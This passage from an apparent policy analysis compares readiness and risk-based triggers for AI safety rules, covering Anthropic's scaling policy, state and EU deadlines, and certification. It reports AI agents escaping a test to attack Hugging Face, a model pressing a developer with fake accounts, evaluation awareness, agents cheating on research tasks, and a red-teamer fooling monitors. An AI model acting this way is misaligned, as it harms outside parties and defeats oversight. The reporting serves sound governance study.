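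They also argue that the delay would be fairly safe, because an AI system too weak to automate compliance is probably too weak to do great harm, at least where the danger grows with general ability. The argument that the trigger is safe depends largely on this claim, which they concede may be wrong. If dangerous abilities arrive before AI can automate compliance, the duty starts too late.

### The sample clause

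One example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports a model's weights without authorisation, if the computing used to train the model cost more than $10 million and the model gives real help in making a pathogen. A model meets the second condition if, compared with using only the internet, it makes a person without advanced training in synthetic biology 50% more likely to succeed or halves the cost. Human experts do much of this testing today, which large developers can afford but smaller ones may not be able to.

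The bill would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system exists which:

- can tell whether the bill covers a given model;
- wrongly flags no more than 1% of the models outside the bill and misses no more than 1% of those inside it;
- is available to all covered firms on fair and non-discriminatory terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation;
- produces a summary that a person can easily review.

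O'Keefe and Frazier offer the numbers as placeholders. They also acknowledge that the text would not force the Secretary to make the finding, and that an administration hostile to regulation could delay it much longer than legislators intended.

The $10,000 pays only for the test. A developer whose model the tool flags can't export it, and may lose far more than that. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who interviewed the two scholars for a podcast, *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), suggested that large technology companies mostly object to the substance of regulation, since the cost of the paperwork is negligible for them. O'Keefe welcomed the point, because cheap compliance would let legislators argue about whether a rule is worth having. But if Rozenshtein is right, a cap on compliance costs won't win over the firms with the most money to lobby.

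A developer can also legally publish its model's weights worldwide during the one-month notice period, and nobody can recall the copies. This gives a firm a reason to release a model early if it doubts the model would pass. The EU's exemption for systems already on sale creates the same incentive.

The wait would also matter more if Congress combined such a trigger with a ban on state AI laws. Developers would lose their state duties immediately but wouldn't take on the federal one until the Secretary acted, if ever. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants any federal bill mainly to set minimum requirements that states may exceed, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

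### Who would build the tool

The price cap that protects small developers also shrinks the toolmaker's reward. In the earlier worked example, an outside supplier needed a prize of at least $40 million. At $10,000 per evaluation, that takes 4,000 paid evaluations, even if running the tool costs nothing. If fifty firms train models expensive enough to need testing, and each tests eight a year, the supplier would take ten years to earn its prize. If it sees only an even chance that the Secretary will declare the tool ready, it needs twice as many sales.

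O'Keefe and Frazier's suggestions for speeding up such tools include a remedy for this. Governments or philanthropists could make an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product once someone has developed it. California made no such promise to its exhaust-device suppliers.

Rozenshtein asked why Silicon Valley would build a compliance tool if its existence would trigger the obligation. O'Keefe replied that antitrust law would probably stop companies from agreeing not to build it, and that the most likely builder is an outsider using a developer's model. If developers refused to help, outsiders could use openly available models, which are not far behind the best. Frazier expected someone to want the government contract.

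The antitrust answer looks optimistic given the Californian record, because the carmakers held to a common position from 1955 to 1964 and the Justice Department did not sue until 1969. A frontier developer could also delay an outsider without any agreement with its rivals. A tool that judges whether a model can help make a pathogen has to handle the questions that developers' filters block, and a developer like Anthropic lifts those filters only for users it trusts. Building the tool on an open model avoids that obstacle, but then a weaker system has to judge stronger ones.

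Some developers might want the tool built. A company that sells access to its models and keeps the weights on its own servers would lose little under the sample bill, while competitors that publish their weights could lose their main way of reaching customers. Such a company might do the research to raise its rivals' costs, like the lower-cost firm in Puller's model. The Secretary would then have to decide whether it is fair for a company to own the test that its competitors must pass.

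Developers can evidently automate some testing when they want to. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system in October 2026 that searches for ways around its filters against biological weapons. The company aimed to match the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for such flaws. But the system tests Anthropic's own defences and doesn't measure how much a model would help a novice make such weapons. Anthropic also faced no new legal duty for finishing it, so the system is weak evidence of what developers would build under a trigger.

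### Proving a 1% error rate

To check the tool, the Secretary would need models already known to be dangerous or harmless. For the Secretary to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the tool would have to catch 299 of them in a row. It would also have to clear 299 harmless models in a row to show that it rarely raises false alarms. If it made one mistake in either group, that group would have to grow to 473. There are probably not hundreds of dangerous models that cost over $10 million to train. Testers could make variants of a few models by training them further, but a tool that correctly judges 299 near-copies may still fail on a new design.

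Establishing the danger of even one model is hard. The bill's definition implies an experiment that compares novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. If 2% succeed with the internet and 3% succeed with the model, a 50% increase, a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the same 50% increase were from 20% to 30%, about 290 people in each group would be enough.

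Anthropic (2026) wrote in a post explaining its new safety policy that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests alone can't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

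This weakens the claim that AI unable to automate compliance is probably not very dangerous. The sample bill covers biology, where a leading developer already treats its models as possibly dangerous and the slow expert work that the tool must replace still gives unclear answers. O'Keefe told Rozenshtein that society probably has a very low tolerance for AI that helps people engineer new pathogens. O'Keefe also said that an automatability trigger suits problems where no catastrophe is likely before the tool arrives. The sample bill therefore looks like a poor place to use such a trigger.

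Even a tool that met the standard would cause disputes. If 10 of every 1,000 models were dangerous, it would flag about 10 harmless models along with the 10 dangerous ones, so about half the developers it stopped would have a fair complaint.

Firms might also train their models to pass the evaluation. Rozenshtein raised this as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Frazier thought firms would have little incentive to do this, since they would carry on as before while the tool did their reporting. That seems right for transparency reports, but under the sample bill a developer that passes may export its model, so it gains by making the model look less capable than it is. O'Keefe and Frazier also point out that someone could train a model against the evaluator to make the model better at engineering pathogens. Selling the tool to every covered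 firm would make that harder to prevent.

### If-then commitments

Developers have handled uncertainty about future dangers with if-then commitments. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

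Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It described the first levels in detail and left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it understood the models better. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

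Because of the promised pause, a capability threshold gives a developer reason to invest before reaching it. It works like a deadline whose date depends on the firm's own progress. Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop filters that screen users' requests and its models' answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated its third level of safeguards, which includes these filters, in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. Anthropic is judging its own policy, so its account deserves some caution, but the filters were a real investment in safety.

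The firm also decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A firm facing an expensive pause has some reason to resolve such doubts in its own favour, though Anthropic has at times applied safeguards while unsure whether a model had reached a threshold.

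A company that sets both its capability thresholds and its safeguards can also change the safeguards as it reaches a threshold. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring that level's security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the dangers at this level did not depend on theft by a few employees, which may be correct.

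The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the thresholds and lists safeguards in two columns, one for the company's own plans and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its third-level safeguards or better ones | Show that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
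| Significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons that could be far worse than COVID-19 | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Show the same for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security for the weights |
| Sabotage sensitive work that people rely on it to do, such as training its successors | Publish its monitoring practices and its estimate of the risk | Show that the model will not carry out such sabotage |
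| Double the pace of AI progress compared with 2018–2024 | Research stronger security, log and analyse all critical development work, and get an outside review | Show that neither states, nor insiders, nor the model itself are likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic has since changed some of these thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated ones for novel weapons and automated AI research.

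### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 has no such unconditional promise.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous to convince them, and American politics had turned against regulation. A single company also could not provide some of the safeguards that the higher levels implied. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably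 need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

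It kept two narrower promises to delay, both for models able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the model is safe.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will hold back until its own protections are as good as theirs.

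A close race with uneven safety standards satisfies neither condition. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so close races are normal. The second promise fits the earlier example of two developers in a level race, but Anthropic would have to know how safe its competitors' models are, and it admits that it will often lack this information.

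Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes Anthropic's old policy as a "binary trigger" and says an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider every developer's safety promises worthless.

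The more serious criticism seems to be that withdrawing the promise damaged other promises. Anthropic's competitive argument was about as strong in 2023, when it made the promise, as in 2026, when it withdrew it. Economists would call this a time-inconsistent rule, and Anthropic was both the firm bound by it and the regulator that waived it. Because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to pause, nobody learned whether it would have done so.

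Nine months later Anthropic did slow down. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

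No threshold forced this delay, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic was under other pressure. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters earlier that month, and a coalition had declared it an unsafe company. The episode shows that a developer can make a large safety investment without a binding trigger. But competitors could not have planned on the delay, so it gave them no assurance that they could slow down too.

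### Where each trigger fails

The two kinds of trigger fail in different situations, depending on whether the danger has arrived and whether anyone has a remedy for it.

| | A remedy is ready | No remedy is ready |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is present | Both triggers start the duty, if someone detects the danger and an official declares the remedy ready | The risk trigger starts a duty that firms can meet only by stopping. The readiness trigger starts nothing, and the danger goes unaddressed |
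| The danger is absent | The readiness trigger starts a duty that prevents little harm yet. The risk trigger starts nothing | Neither trigger starts a duty. The risk trigger gives firms a reason to prepare a remedy, while the readiness trigger relies on outsiders to develop one |

Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons belong in the top left, because the company had a workable remedy and used it without being sure that the danger was present. O'Keefe and Frazier's trigger works best in the bottom left, because a duty that starts too early costs little if compliance really is cheap.

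Both designs may soon do badly at protecting weights against the strongest state attackers. A firm that reaches a risk trigger without the required protection must stop work or get the rule changed, and Anthropic changed its rule before reaching that point. The risk trigger at least makes the problem visible, since Anthropic had to publish its reasons and answer its critics. Under a readiness trigger, a Secretary of Commerce who never declared a compliance tool ready would not have to explain why.

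Amodei's latest proposal would fill the same gap with a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, one of five principles for legislation listed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Nolan reports that he has in mind a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. Crossing a capability threshold would start the wait, and no firm could claim to be unable to comply, because it would only have to hold off on that use of the model. An automatability trigger could never start this duty, because no tool can shorten the required wait.

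A compulsory wait would bind every covered developer, but it would guarantee only a delay. A developer could spend the 60 days testing the new model, or preparing to start building the next one on day 61.

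## What frontier AI developers did when dates were set

Frontier developers have already faced several fixed deadlines, so there is a short record of how they respond. Most were deadlines to publish something, which makes the response easy to see. It is much harder to tell whether a deadline led any developer to spend more on safety.

| Rule | Date | Main demands on the largest developers | Highest fine |
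|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Paris summit, February 2025 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | None |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Document models, and assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
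| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register, publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### The promise due in Paris

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later, and the UK government was still adding names to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit, in Paris. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a framework naming the level at which it would treat a risk as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to release details of these thresholds before the Paris summit and to assign "sufficient resources" to the work. Nobody had the power to punish a company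 that broke these promises.

Three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published detailed policies before Seoul, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. By March 2025, the month after the Paris summit, METR counted twelve. The nine newcomers included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

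The other eight signatories missed the date. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI.

Seventeen companies had no framework before Seoul, and about half of them had one within weeks of the deadline. In December 2025 METR still counted twelve. If companies had been writing up their practices whenever it suited them, a few more frameworks should have appeared during those nine months. The date therefore probably affected when companies published, even without a penalty. But it had no further effect on companies that missed it, because the commitments set no second date.

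### A code in place of standards

The EU's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, before there were technical standards for them. Until standards exist, the AI Act lets developers show that they comply by signing and following a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with support from the Commission's AI Office. It was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began.

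The Commission kept the date for the model rules even though the code was late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Lawmakers later postponed the high-risk rules because their standards were late. The model rules may have avoided postponement because the Commission organised the drafting of the code itself, while it had to wait for outside committees to write the high-risk standards. Also, only a few companies make large general-purpose models, and several already had safety frameworks to draw on.

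On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for the evaluations had 36 staff that week (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Only 22 days later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

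### California's law and OpenAI's two frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect about three months after the governor signed it in September 2025. The short notice was reasonable because developers had to create little that was new. According to the law firm DWT (2025), a developer counts as meeting the transparency requirement if it already includes the required information in its system card, the report it releases with a model. Large developers must also send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

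Anthropic had endorsed the bill, and it published a compliance framework in December 2025, before the law took effect. OpenAI had opposed the bill. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, more than four months after the California law took effect, nine months after the EU's duties began and less than three months before the Commission could start imposing fines. That timing fits a firm that prepares for the date enforcement begins rather than the date its duties begin, though one company's timing is weak evidence.

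OpenAI may not have been late, though, because it had published a Preparedness Framework long before. OpenAI says the older document remains the foundation of its approach and the new one explains how its practices correspond to legal requirements.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 under both documents. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber abilities "High", which the watchdog says should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own (Model Republic, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it needed the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do.

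The second accusation concerns OpenAI's new framework, in which the company said it would place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI did assess both models under its older framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it complied.

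SB 53 holds each company to rules the company writes itself, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise little. A developer that never mentioned risk tiers could not have broken a promise to assign them, and OpenAI's ambiguous wording in February gave it a defence that precise wording would not have.

### An attack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A lawsuit later alleged that about 700 agents (AI systems acting with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI's framework, then two months old, had a section on detecting and responding to critical incidents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

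SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident because, according to the state, it fell below the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Before passing the bill, legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Mission Local reported that the law also didn't cover later cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems.

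Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two much older bodies of law, unfair competition and public nuisance. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and refused to give investigators details. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, 27 of which it had publicly disclosed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

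The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. That would come to about $400,000 if a court counted one violation per incident, but it might count many more. The state also wants court orders and any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI has yet to answer most of this in court.

The attack did change the politics of the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Two days after the attorney general sued, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

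### New York prepares while Colorado postpones

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. So far the date has mostly put pressure on the state. Its new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Under a readiness trigger, the state would have had no deadline for any of these steps.

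New York's incident rule has a gap like California's. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), incident reports can't be obtained through public records requests, and loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore go unreported in New York too, unless it fell under another of the law's categories.

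Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. It would have regulated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, from 1 February 2026. Legislators first moved the start to 30 June. On 9 April xAI, the developer of the Grok models, asked a court to block the act as unconstitutional, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*. Five weeks later the state repealed the act and passed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

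Businesses have also asked for more time under the replacement. The attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026, less than three months before the start date, and said enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind the state and gives firms no basis for planning. The Chamber wanted the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules, which amounts to a readiness trigger that depends on the regulator and has no latest start date. Failing that, it asked for a grace period or staged dates.

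Colorado's law was harder to put into effect than the frontier laws because it covered employers, banks and many other businesses that had no suitable paperwork and could argue that the state had not yet told them what to do. A frontier developer could hardly make that argument about publishing a framework when a dozen companies already had one. The deadlines for frontier AI may have held largely because they required so little.

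### What the documents show about spending

None of the four rules in the table sets a minimum for safety spending or requires developers to publish what they spend. In July 2023, OpenAI voluntarily promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team broke up within a year, and people familiar with its work told reporters that it never received that share. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise while it stood. Anthropic recently moved more than 100 staff to safety and security work, a rare figure of this kind, but no legal deadline prompted the move.

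In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, published an index in which outside experts graded seven developers. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta and xAI a D, and Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. The experts relied on public material and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a developer that had good safety practices but disclosed little about them would score badly.

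The three companies that had policies before Seoul ranked highest. Meta and xAI, which published frameworks around the time of the Paris deadline, ranked well below them. This fits the view that the dates mostly reflected existing differences between companies. Brookings makes a similar point about SB 53, which it says largely puts into law what major companies already claim to do.

That explanation is incomplete. Nine companies wrote frameworks they did not have before Seoul, and OpenAI committed in its new document to assess loss of control, which it had not done in the older one. But if the Midas Project is right, OpenAI did not carry out that assessment, so the law led to a new written commitment but little new work.

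This is unsurprising given the size of the fines. In the earlier worked example, a firm with no working method lost $230 million, which was enough to justify $20 million of research. A $1 million fine may be enough to make a company write a framework, which takes some staff time, but it can't justify research on that scale. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover could, since it reaches 230 million once a company's turnover passes about 7.7 billion. If fines drive safety investment, the effect should appear in how developers respond to the Commission after August 2026, and there has been little time to observe that.

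Ziosi and colleagues would judge SB 53 by another standard. In their account, the law exists to produce evidence for later rules by trusting companies to design their own practices and giving the state some power to check them. But those checks are weak. The advocacy group ARI pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does not require outside auditors. California does receive confidential summaries of developers' internal risk assessments, and the AI Office can now demand documents from developers, so officials may learn how much work supports the frameworks well before the public does.

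## Who could certify that an AI safety method is ready

Officials can check that a developer has submitted a risk assessment, but under a readiness trigger someone would also have to decide whether the method it describes works. California's board could make that decision for exhaust devices because it could compare a tailpipe reading with a numerical limit, and another laboratory could repeat the measurement.

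Nobody can directly measure whether a frontier model is safe. Testers put the model in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. The count depends on which situations they thought of and on whether the model recognises a test and behaves better as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Cars can have a similar problem, as when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during the official test. Measurements on ordinary roads led to its exposure in 2015. Regulators can measure a car's exhaust on the road, but testers cannot check a model's worst possible behaviour by letting it happen.

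A 2026 dispute shows how hard it is to interpret even a clear result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised they were being tested. An official would need to know which explanation is right before certifying the newer training methods.

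### Low risk without a working method

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

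A finding that a model poses little risk therefore does not show that a safety method works. An official applying a readiness trigger to misalignment in October 2026 should have concluded that no method was ready, so the duty would not have started. The wait would have looked harmless because the risk was low, but the risk was low mostly because the models' capabilities were still limited, which becomes less true with each new model.

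METR's review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

In other 2026 reviews of Anthropic, METR also accepted a low estimate of the risk more readily than the argument for it. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It worried that evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment tests, and said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding before release would not have that evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research.

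### Duties whose readiness someone could test now

Misalignment is the hardest case. For several other duties, an official could find out within months whether firms are able to comply.

| Duty | A test of readiness | What it would probably find in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | File a trial report with the authority, and plant fake incidents in a developer's logs to see whether it finds them | Firms can comply, but may miss some incidents |
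| Protect model weights | Pay skilled attackers to try to steal them | Good protection against ordinary criminals is achievable; protection against the strongest states is not |
| Run a specified evaluation | Have two teams run it on the same model and compare results | Firms can comply wherever the law names the test |
| Mark AI-generated content | Edit marked text, sound, images and video, then run the detector | Marks on images and video mostly survive; marks on text and sound mostly do not |
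| Show that a model is not misaligned | None that experts agree on | Unknown |

Incident reporting needs an authority that can receive reports, and it is easy to check whether one exists. It also needs developers to notice their own incidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found that set in August while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A law could have required all this work long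 ago, and an earlier duty to show the files to an outsider might have revealed the fourth incident sooner.

A law on weight security has to specify which attackers the weights must be protected from. RAND found that no one can yet keep weights from the most capable states, which means that a test for that level exists and firms would fail it. Hired attackers can produce similarly definite answers about other safeguards. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, so engineers can see what to fix.

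A specified evaluation produces a number that others can check, but a small test leaves a wide margin of error. If AISI's 43 runs, nine of which showed misbehaviour, were a fair sample, the true rate in that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. A law could require enough runs to narrow that range, but the number would still describe only that exercise.

Tests exist for watermarks on AI-generated content, but nobody has set a passing score. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested four watermarks, one from Google and three from Meta, on five outputs each. For text and sound, the detectors found the mark in nine of ten originals but in only one of 20 copies after ordinary changes such as paraphrasing or playing a clip at a different speed. For images and video, they found it in all ten originals and 19 of 20 altered copies.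 Neither the AI Act nor California's law on the subject specifies how much editing a mark must survive, and Nemecek and colleagues point out that a rule cannot cite a benchmark that does not exist. The EU's marking duty nevertheless began on a fixed date, 2 August 2026, and for now providers check their marks with their own tests.

### Whether AI can do the judging

O'Keefe and Frazier would wait for an automated tool that errs no more than 1% of the time. Research published in August 2026 suggests that AI systems can already do useful safety research when they receive a score for their work, but that they judge poorly without one.

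In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) used AI agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI can speed up work on problems people already know how to measure, though success on small models may not carry over to the largest ones.

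Four Signals' *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) reports in its headline that the AI tried to cheat 2.4% of the time. Even that low rate is a problem for a certifier, because an agent that tried 500 variations of a method would attempt to cheat about 12 times, and any cheat that worked would appear among the best results.

In the second study, *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models can tell which of two proposals for safety research is better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals, then had experienced safety researchers score each from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept only the 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the resulting labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing.

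Fable 5 scored 60% on only 92 pairs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, and it may have been little better than chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra below it. The sample is too small to prove that models are getting worse at this, but there is no sign in it that they are improving as they have at coding.

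Even after discussion and with the unclear cases removed, an expert would probably disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs. An official who asked one respected researcher whether a safety method was promising could easily get a different answer from another. Agreement would probably be lower on a new and disputed method, the kind a certifier would most often face.

Models do much better when experiments have a score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight fixed research problems, and a separate AI agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same result as the best human expert with less than half as much computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost. Models probably did better than in TASTE because a model solving a fixed problem finds out whether its last idea worked. Baig and colleagues note that much of safety research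 offers no such feedback, because it concerns future systems or what a model believes and intends.

AI also cannot yet be relied on to write the tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This may change soon, because the newest models reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

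### Candidate certifiers

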